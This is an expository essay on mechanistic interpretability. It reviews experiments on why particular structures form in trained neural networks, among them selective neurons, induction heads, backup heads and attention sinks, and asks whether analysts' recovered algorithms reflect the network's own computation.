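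These results explain why a network has one internal structure and not another, but only for very simple networks. Simon and colleagues list the main problems for realistic networks as open, though they expect a theory to solve them within a decade. They don't know whether training generally favours simple functions in any precise sense, as Wurgaft and colleagues had to assume. It is also unclear how to define a feature or a circuit mathematically, and in what sense networks from different training runs learn the same things.

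Even a successful theory would tell an analyst only a limited amount about a particular network. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe mainly averages over many weights and examples, and to be too low-level to determine by itself what a part of a network means. They place a model's personality, for which they cite Betley and colleagues, at the level furthest from their theory. For modular addition, such a theory might explain why transformers tend to use a handful of frequencies, but it would be less likely to explain why one network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 if a different random start would have given it five others.

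## How can one test why a particular part is there?

A theory of training would mostly describe averages, so an analyst who wants to know why one network contains a particular part has to investigate that network. Most researchers look only at the finished version. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argues that this makes it hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story. She gives the example of Europeans who thought for centuries that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was hosting an honoured guest. That story fits everything one can see at the nest, and it would have been hard to recognise that the bird was being tricked without considering how cuckoos came to use other birds' nests.

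Saphra suggests several ways a finished network could mislead researchers. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful only early in training. It may be a side effect that never did anything. It may have needed some other structure to form first, or it may have crowded out a competitor that has since disappeared. Gould and Lewontin criticized biologists on similar grounds. But biologists have to reconstruct most of evolution from fossils and living species, whereas researchers can save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at any point in training and examine them later. Saphra therefore asks researchers to repeat each analysis on several checkpoints.

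She had to do this in her own work on text classifiers. Like the 100 copies of BERT, her networks had ended up in distinct clusters, some of which generalised better than others. Training might have trapped the worse networks, or they might only have been moving more slowly towards the better cluster. The checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of a cluster became more closely connected to it as training went on, although some other networks moved to a better one.

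In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), a Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra says that most researchers try to find out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. She acknowledges that researchers can show that a neuron responds to a certain property without knowing the network's history. She also says they can't establish causes just by watching training, any more than biologists can study antibiotic resistance without exposing bacteria to antibiotics. Finding out why a model works as it does usually takes experiments on training as well as records of it.

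### Four answers and what they predict

A part may be there because training kept it for what it does now, which would give it a selected-effect function. It may have been useful earlier and persisted. It may be a by-product of something else that training kept. Or it may be an accident of initialisation, meaning that different random starting weights would not have led to it.

These answers predict different results from four experiments. Researchers can ablate the part in the finished network or in earlier checkpoints. They can also train the network again while suppressing the part, usually by adding a penalty to the loss, or train it again without the data that seem to produce the part.

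| Why the part is there | Ablation at the end | Ablation at earlier checkpoints | Suppression during training | Removal of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for its present use | Performance falls | Performance falls once the part has formed | Performance suffers even if suppression starts late, unless another part takes over | The part forms late, weakly or not at all |
| Useful earlier | Little change | Performance falls early in training, but much less later | Harmful from the start, nearly harmless later | Matters early in training, but not later |
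| By-product | Little change | Little change at any stage | Little harm, if whatever produces the part stays intact | The part goes only if the structure that produces it goes |
| Accident of initialisation | Usually little change | Usually little change | Little harm | No particular data matter |

None of these experiments is a good test of whether a part is an accident of initialisation. To test that, researchers have to train the network again from a different random start and see whether the part reappears. A part can also have more than one explanation. For example, training may reliably produce an induction head somewhere in a network, while the starting weights determine which head it is.

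Ablation at the end is by far the easiest of the experiments, but it can make a useless part look important. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French may merely interact strongly with the rest of the model. A vestigial part can interact this way if newer parts have come to cancel its output. Suppose an old part adds 2 to a token's score and a newer part subtracts 2. Removing only the old part lowers the score by 2, although the network would do just as well with both parts removed. Ablation can also make an important part look useless if other parts compensate for its loss.

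### Neurons that respond to one kind of image

ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, has class-selective neurons in its early and middle layers. Each responds mainly to one category, such as cats. Several studies had found that a classifier loses little accuracy without such neurons. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why these neurons form at all.

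They measured how selective each neuron is by comparing its average activity for its favourite category, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all the others, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A neuron whose activation averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1. In the early and middle layers, average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), dropped over the next few, and settled at a lower level for the rest of the 90 epochs.

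Next, they ablated neurons at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. This reduced accuracy more in the first few epochs than later, at least in two of the three groups of layers they examined, which is roughly what one would expect of a part that was useful earlier. But removing neurons at random reduced accuracy even more at every stage, so the selective neurons were never the most important in these layers.

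The clearest evidence comes from Ranadive and colleagues, who added a penalty for selectivity in these layers to the training loss. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy was significantly lower throughout training. When it began after five epochs, or even after one, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one. They conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are vestiges of a brief period when such neurons helped it learn. They suspect that the layers work almost like one simple layer at first, which lets later layers use crude guesses from earlier ones, but they don't know how this helps the network in the long run.

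The late suppression shows fairly convincingly that the network can do without these neurons after the first epoch. It is less certain that they were useful before then. At the penalty strength used in the main experiment, an average selectivity of 0.5 would add 10 to the loss, while guessing at random among 1,000 categories gives a loss of only 6.9. The same penalty did little harm later, so its size alone can't explain the damage from early suppression, but an untrained network may be easier to disrupt. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also made the network worse. When the researchers lifted the penalty after a few epochs, the network recovered over more than 20 epochs, which suggests that the neurons speed up learning but aren't required for it.

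Saphra told Quanta Magazine that a network performs better if researchers prevent class-selective neurons from developing. Some earlier experiments with milder suppression did find improvements, but in ResNet-50 the result depends on when suppression starts and how strong it is.

### Attention that follows grammar

BERT learns by filling in missing words, and some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may attend from "nests" to the adjective "ugly" and another from "nests" to the verb "builds". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, measured this specialisation by testing how well they could infer a sentence's grammatical relations from the attention weights.

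The specialised heads appeared abruptly, together with a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at a test in which it has to prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair. The order suggests that the attention makes the grammatical ability possible, but both could also result from something else. To find out, the researchers (Saphra was one of them) added a term to the loss:

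$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically connected words, and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 training steps, the results were as follows:

| Attention to grammatically connected words | Loss on missing words | Score on grammar test |
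|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the grammar test. The model that the researchers penalised throughout training did worse on both measures and never showed the usual sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs this attention for grammar. That is probably right, but the penalty raises the training loss whenever any head attends strongly from a word to its grammatical partners. A model that can hardly attend to the subject of a sentence will have trouble choosing the form of the verb. So the experiment is stronger evidence that the model needs information from those words than that it needs specialised heads to get it.

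The brief penalty instead lowered the loss slightly but significantly, although the difference on the grammar test was not significant. After longer training, the advantage was no longer significant either. The researchers explain the result by competition between strategies. With the penalty on, the loss fell sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than the usual drop, which suggests that the model had found another way of predicting words. On their account, attention to grammar normally interferes with this strategy, so delaying it briefly lets the model benefit from both.

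The results depended heavily on when the penalty ended. If it lasted much longer, the specialised attention never made its usual sudden appearance. The models did worst when the penalty ended while the other strategy was taking hold. Someone who had tried only the short penalty might have concluded that the attention was a hindrance, while the permanent penalty alone might have made it seem indispensable. Together, the experiments suggest that training keeps the attention because it is useful for grammar, but that it forms earlier than would be best for the model.

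### Which texts produce induction heads?

An induction head lowers the loss on repetitive text, but this alone doesn't show that repetitive text is why the head forms. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this by finding the training texts that contribute most to forming such heads and then removing or duplicating them.

They estimated the influence of each text $z$ on a head by

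$$I(z)=-\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla f$$

where the slopes $\nabla$ cover only the head's own weights. The first factor, with its minus sign, is the direction in which training on the text pushes those weights. The last is the direction that would improve the head's score $f$ on a test of induction. $H^{-1}$ corrects for how sharply the loss curves. Ignoring this correction, suppose a text would change two weights by +0.02 and −0.01, and the score rises by 5 per unit of the first weight and by 2 per unit of the second. The influence is then 0.02 × 5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.08.

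The most influential texts were highly repetitive. Many were computer markup or mathematical typesetting, and one was a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". This is expected, since the method is designed to find texts that improve copying, so the retraining is much better evidence. In four small language models with 14 to 160 million weights, removing the most influential texts (at most a tenth of the total) delayed or weakened the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating the same number of random texts had almost no effect.

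Yet the models ended up with similar induction scores whether the researchers had removed the texts or duplicated them. Even when Chen, Luo and Pan ignored 95 per cent of the texts while the heads would normally form, the scores still rose noticeably, probably because most texts repeat themselves to some extent and the remaining ones have the same effect more slowly. An experimenter who compared only the finished models might have concluded that repetitive text had nothing to do with the heads.

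These results are good evidence that induction heads form because they help the model predict repeated text, and that no particular set of documents is necessary. Texts that the researchers selected for one induction head also strengthened the model's other induction heads. One would expect this if the data explain why a model has induction heads at all, and the starting weights explain which heads become induction heads.

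The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text also rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability. But the same repetitive texts could also have improved other parts of the models, and the researchers accept that hidden causes of this kind remain possible.

### Spare heads that nobody designed

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store, ending with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

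The researchers found a circuit of 26 heads that produces most of this behavior. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and record where. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". Heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. Some of the heads that detect the repetition are induction heads. In this circuit, they help to mark where the repeated name first occurred instead of predicting the next word, so a head may have a use quite different from the one it was named for.

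When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in scores, fell by only 5 per cent, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers identified eight of these and called them backup name movers.

A network's heads don't fail in ordinary use, so a spare head that starts up when the main one fails wouldn't lower the loss, and there would be no training pressure to keep it. An engineer who found such a spare in a machine would assume that somebody had designed it, since backup parts are a standard precaution.

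Wang and colleagues suggested that the reason was dropout, a technique used to train some networks. It randomly switches off some of a network's internal activity at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. If heads often fail during training, a spare does lower the loss. The backup heads would then have been useful in this way throughout training, but not afterward.

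This hypothesis predicts that networks trained without dropout have no such spares. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout. They gave it prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. In many cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the most likely answer also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they made up for about 70 per cent of the loss in the answer's score.

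This shows that a network trained without dropout can still compensate for ablation. McGrath and colleagues say that it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2, a different model in which the backups are individual heads rather than whole layers. A stricter test would be to train two copies of GPT-2, one with dropout and one without, and compare their backup heads.

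McGrath and colleagues then looked for another purpose for the spares. They conjecture that gradient descent may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, so that training contains a kind of natural dropout. This is a good example of what Gould and Lewontin objected to, which is replacing one failed proposed purpose with another.

### Compensation as a by-product

It may be a mistake to look for a purpose at all. Rushing and Nanda (2024) write in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that they at first assumed models repaired themselves intentionally. They then found that part of the effect comes from the network's normalisation layers.

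Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network usually makes the total activity smaller. The final normalisation divides by the size of the activity, so it now divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for slightly more. If $S$ is the size before the ablation and $S'$ the size after it, the score of the right token changes by

$$\Delta\text{score}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

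where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's own contribution, and no other part of the network responds. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. More than a third of the damage has disappeared, although no other part has taken over the head's job.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on average across many layers, normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a removed head's direct contribution. They warn that this figure is rough, because the amount varies enormously from token to token. Still, this is a clear case of a by-product, because the rescaling happens at every token whether or not a head has been removed, and it would have this effect even if compensation had never lowered the loss.

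Rushing and Nanda found another cause in neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier parts. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the two together add 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1. The neuron has only stopped cancelling, but to someone who knew only the head's contribution, the network would seem to have repaired most of the damage. They report that McDougall and colleagues had already traced part of the backup behaviour in GPT-2 to copy suppression, in which certain heads do this kind of cancelling.

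The question then becomes why networks cancel their own output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them do so all the time, even without ablation. In five of the seven families of language models studied, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer contributed. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). If both contributions are the same size, this means the later layer cancels about a fifth of the earlier one.

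Patrawala and colleagues also followed Saphra's advice and looked at checkpoints. In one 7-billion-weight model, the pattern was absent after 5 per cent of training, began to appear by 21 per cent, and then kept getting stronger. It therefore comes from training rather than directly from the architecture, and it doesn't look vestigial. They interpret it as one layer producing candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. Checkpoints can't confirm this, so researchers would have to test it by suppressing the cancelling during training and seeing what got worse.

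Cancelling between neighbouring layers can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families that lack it. Patrawala and colleagues point out that both families use dropout, which may be why they lack this cancelling.

In GPT-2, the backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that they may be name movers in later layers that do nothing when an earlier head has already moved the name. If so, training could have kept them for their work on other text, and their usefulness as backups would be a by-product. This explanation doesn't apply to every head. Rushing and Nanda note that induction heads, for example, don't seem to have such replacements. So far, by-products explain a good part of what looked like designed redundancy, but nobody has explained all of it.

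### Attention to the first token

Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it carries little information. Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this is useful because it prevents a model from mixing too much information between positions. Under the usual attention formula, an attention head's weights must add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing. With ten equally relevant positions, it would give each a weight of 0.1 and blend them. If the head instead gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and takes almost no information from it, the current position stays nearly unchanged.

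Gu and colleagues, in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained fairly small models with a formula that doesn't make the proportions add up to one, and the strong attention to the first token didn't develop. That attention could still be useful, even if it is a by-product of the usual formula. The final insertion sort in the C++ routine is there only because quicksort leaves short pieces unsorted, and it is still useful. In the same way, attending to the first token may solve a problem that the usual formula creates. To test this, researchers could keep the usual formula and penalise attention to the first token during training. If Barbero and colleagues are right, the model should get worse, whereas a mere by-product could disappear without harm.

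### What the tests cost

Ablating a part of a finished network takes little computation, so McGrath and colleagues could do it for every layer of a model with 7 billion weights. Testing earlier checkpoints takes only a little more, if the developers saved and released them. In The Gradient, Saphra lists a few families of models with public checkpoints, most of them small by current standards. She tells Quanta Magazine that companies rarely give outsiders checkpoints, even when they allow some access to a model's internals.

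Suppression and data removal take much more computation because they require new training runs, which must be repeated because two networks can differ by chance. Comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with networks suppressed from six different starting points, with five runs of each, would require training 35 networks to learn about one kind of neuron. Chen, Luo and Pan saved computation by changing the data only during the short period in which induction heads form, sometimes starting from a public checkpoint. Even so, they retrained only models with up to 160 million weights. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, they calculated which texts had the most influence but didn't test the result, because retraining would have taken too much computation.

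When several runs of the same model already exist, researchers can compare them as a cheaper natural experiment. If networks with more of a structure are consistently better at a task, the two are probably connected. However, in the experiments on BERT, runs with more grammatical attention were not better at grammar, although suppressing that attention did damage grammatical ability. Outsiders can seldom see more than one run of the largest models.

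Suppression also requires a formula that measures how much of the part a network has. Ranadive and colleagues used a selectivity index, and Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used software to mark the grammatical connections throughout Wikipedia. Researchers therefore need a fairly good account of what a part does before they can write such a formula and test why the part is there. The companies that train the largest models could run these tests on them, but they would have to pay for at least some of another training run to learn the history of a single part.

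## Is a recovered algorithm the network's own or the analyst's?

Experiments on training can show why a part is there only if researchers have described the part correctly, and sometimes more than one description fits. This happens in software too. Suppose a line in a program tests whether the last binary digit of a number is 1. It may be checking whether the number is odd, or it may be checking the last of several on/off settings that the programmer packed into one number. The two readings give the same result for every number, so no one can tell which is right by running the line. A maintainer who wants to rearrange the settings needs to know, and can usually find out from a variable name, a comment or the programmer.

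A trained network has no designer who can say which description of its algorithm was intended. If two descriptions fit equally well, either some further fact about the network favours one of them or the analyst has to choose.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Researchers have disagreed in this way about small networks that learned to multiply permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and multiplying two permutations means doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to multiply. These permutations form what mathematicians call a group. The numbers in modular addition form a simpler group, which networks can handle by placing the numbers on circles.

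Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the circles are a special case of a general algorithm. It relies on representation theory, which replaces each member of a group with a matrix (a square table of numbers), so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the members. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for two permutations $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

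$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$ and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when $c$ is the right answer. In one representation that the networks often learned, it equals the number of objects that $c$ puts in the correct place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, an answer with two objects swapped scores 2, and an answer with every object in the wrong place scores −1.

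Chughtai and colleagues' evidence looked strong. In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. The input weights for the permutations could have used 120 independent directions but used only the 17 that belong to these two representations. The researchers could also extract the matrix for the product from the hidden neurons. When they removed the larger representation's share of that product, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 from guessing. They found the same algorithm in networks trained on seven different groups, although the networks differed in which representations they learned.

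In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a hidden neuron took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. A coset here is a set of permutations that share a property, such as moving object 1 to position 5.

A neuron can help determine whether the product of two permutations moves object 1 to position 5. The permutation that acts first moves object 1 to position $k$, and the one that acts second moves whatever is in position $j$ to position 5, so object 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when $j=k$. In an example like the one Stander and colleagues give, each position has a different number from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron adds the number for $j$ to the negative of the number for $k$, and the sum is zero only when $j=k$. The neuron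 outputs positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so whenever it is active, object 1 can't be in position 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the first neuron's sum is negative. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and neurons for all of them can together rule out every wrong answer.

This account explains much of the earlier evidence. If the network scores an answer by how many of these cosets the answer shares with the correct product, it is counting the objects that the answer puts in the correct place, and that count is the trace plus one. The scores therefore fit both accounts, which differ on how the network computes them. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simplest representation, a single number that records whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps.

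They also tested their account by intervening on the networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did no harm. When they made the neurons output the absolute value of their input, so that negative sums counted as well as positive ones, the networks still got every answer right and the loss fell. One would expect this if all that matters is whether the sum is zero, but would have no reason to expect it from the matrix account.

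### What decided between them

Both accounts were incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the networks had learned small sets of vectors, which the matrices noticed by Chughtai and colleagues rearrange. The cosets noticed by Stander and colleagues are the sets of permutations that send a given vector to the same place. For five objects, the simplest set of vectors is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each hidden neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors, and a complete circuit for this set needs all 25 pairs.

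The network also learns a direction that gives each vector a number, $n_1$ to $n_5$. Let $\pi$ be the permutation that one would have to insert between $a$ and $b$ to get $c$ as the product. For the five-vector case, the score that Wu and colleagues derive then simplifies to

$$\text{score}(c)=\frac{S}{4}-\frac{5}{4}\sum_{j}\max\!\left(0,\;n_{\pi(j)}-n_j\right)$$

where $S$ is the sum of $\max(0,\,n_i-n_j)$ over all pairs. For the right answer $\pi$ moves nothing, so the second term is zero. If the five numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, as in the coset example, $S$ is 40 and the right answer scores 10. An answer for which $\pi$ exchanges the vectors numbered 4 and 2 scores 7.5, and one for which it exchanges those numbered 4 and −4 scores 0.

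The vectors also explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled the researchers. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest suitable set has five vectors for the first representation and ten for the second, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. This is good evidence that the vectors are more than a convenient way for mathematicians to describe the network, because they help predict what training produces.

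Wu and colleagues then tested explanations by whether they help to prove that a network is accurate. Anyone can find a network's accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs, without understanding anything about it. A good explanation should let a program guarantee the accuracy with less work. Their program builds an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then works out how much the real network's scores could differ. If the right answer leads by 2.5 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must be right too.

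On 100 networks, this program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. In many of the failures, the researchers found that the network did not match their description, for example because some pairs of vectors were missing. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues report no such program for the matrix account, which doesn't specify how the neurons do the multiplication.

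A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, and Wu and colleagues accept that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned the coset account into a program. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe, and got results in the same direction. So the interventions supported the coset account less strongly than they had seemed to.

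Researchers made progress on this dispute without a designer to consult, because the rival accounts turned out to be partial descriptions of the same weights. The successful proofs show that the vectors are enough to account for a network's accuracy, which neither earlier account had achieved, but they don't rule out other descriptions that would do as well. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks that learned the task, even though it is tiny and mathematicians understand it completely.

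### How many explanations pass the usual tests?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation. They applied the statistical idea of identifiability to explanations. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations and test each one.

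Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR from simpler operations is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true and the second false, or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues count 56 such formulas with up to three layers of operations, and a programmer would have written one of them.

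Researchers can look for a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network in isolation and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit, consistent with its activity. They found 535.8 ways per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. In the standard test, they replace the activity of some neurons with those neurons' activity on a different input, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network runs the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is "at least one, and not both", and one input is true and the other false. If an analyst gives the neurons that supposedly represent "both" the activity they have when both inputs are true, the output should change from true to false.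 Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms on the network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match them to its neurons.

These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Adding a harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit, so many of the explanations must be nearly the same. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from the random noise the researchers added, and an explanation can easily get four cases right. When the networks had to learn several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions.

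Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Méloux and colleagues say that large language models may not have this problem, but that somebody would have to show why.

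Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. In these experiments it never narrowed the candidates to one, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues think stricter tests might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify anything it leaves out. The proofs of accuracy in the permutation networks are similarly strict, because anything the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee.

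### Readable features in random networks

An analyst can even find a plausible description where training has produced nothing to describe. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, the networks researchers usually train for sparse dictionary learning. The study applied them to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies of these models with random weights.

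They judged the results with a common automatic score. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation, such as "words for animals". A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages are the ones that activate the latent. In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained ones.

A likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into similar activity each time, so a latent can respond to one particular word, and a description such as "the word *cat*" is easy to get right. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the network a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The random models' latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that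 they represent something more abstract, but the score didn't reflect this difference.

An analyst can therefore succeed at Biggerstaff's concept assignment even in a random network, but those concepts give information only about the text, not about what the network learned. So a high score is poor evidence that a latent plays a part in a learned computation.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models. They found a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models, and they cite work on chess in which the method extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The sensible response is to run the same analysis on a random copy of the network and count only what the trained network adds.

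### Is there a tidy design to find?

So far the difficulty has been that too many descriptions fit, but it may also be that no simple description fits well, because the network is a mess. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suggest that ordinary training tends to produce such networks, with what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept by several unconnected mechanisms, for instance by doing arithmetic one way in calculus problems and another in physics problems. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background. They compare such a network to spaghetti code, full of special cases and copied passages, and contrast it with clean software that defines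 each function once.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. An analyst can run it on every point and display each neuron's outputs as a picture, which shows how the network builds up the image. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. They compared a Picbreeder network that draws a skull with another network they trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

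The two networks produce the same image in very different ways. The Picbreeder network is fairly orderly, with neurons that correspond to sensible parts and regularities of the picture, while the trained network is fractured and entangled. Changing a single weight was also much more likely to vary the image in a meaningful way in the Picbreeder network than in the trained one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as one of networks that have equivalent outputs but differ under intervention.

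Nobody designed the inside of the Picbreeder network either, since visitors saw only the images. So a network can have a tidy structure without a designer, and the lack of a designer doesn't explain why the other network isn't tidy. Kumar and colleagues suspect the cause is training towards a single fixed target, and they expect evolution towards such a target to have the same effect.

However, a network that draws one skull is very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis and don't say that all gradient descent must produce such disorder. The networks that learned modular addition show that it doesn't always do so, although some of them ran several imperfect algorithms side by side.

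### Training a network to be readable

If ordinary training produces tangled networks, engineers can try to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

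The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks and used ablation to find the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, the model did badly at that task.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The complete circuit has only nine connections.

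Another circuit decides whether a list is inside another list, so that the model can close it with the right number of brackets. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which might fall below the threshold. The model did fail on longer nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the kind of test that Naur's idea of a theory requires, because the researchers used their understanding to predict behaviour they had not used to form it.

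Gao and colleagues write that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run and will probably never match the most capable models. They haven't managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits to explain by hand because those looked simple, and each took about a day.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of ordinary models. That supports Gao and colleagues' claim about sparse models, but it also suggests that the restriction on the weights produces the readable structure, and that better tools wouldn't find it in ordinary networks.

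These results don't contradict Kumar and colleagues. Both groups found that networks with the same or nearly the same behaviour can have very different structures depending on how they came about. Small circuits also don't show that a network is free of fracture, because a model could have a small circuit for each of 20 tasks and still handle the same concept separately in several of them.

Gao and colleagues propose explaining an existing ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into the other at every layer. The pair is trained to keep the ordinary model's output nearly the same when part of the computation runs in the sparse model. They describe their results so far as preliminary. Like Ornburn and Rugaber's recovered designs, the sparse model would be tidier than the original, and the bridges would partly serve the purpose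 of their list of decisions. But one would still have to check how much of the ordinary model's behaviour the translation loses.

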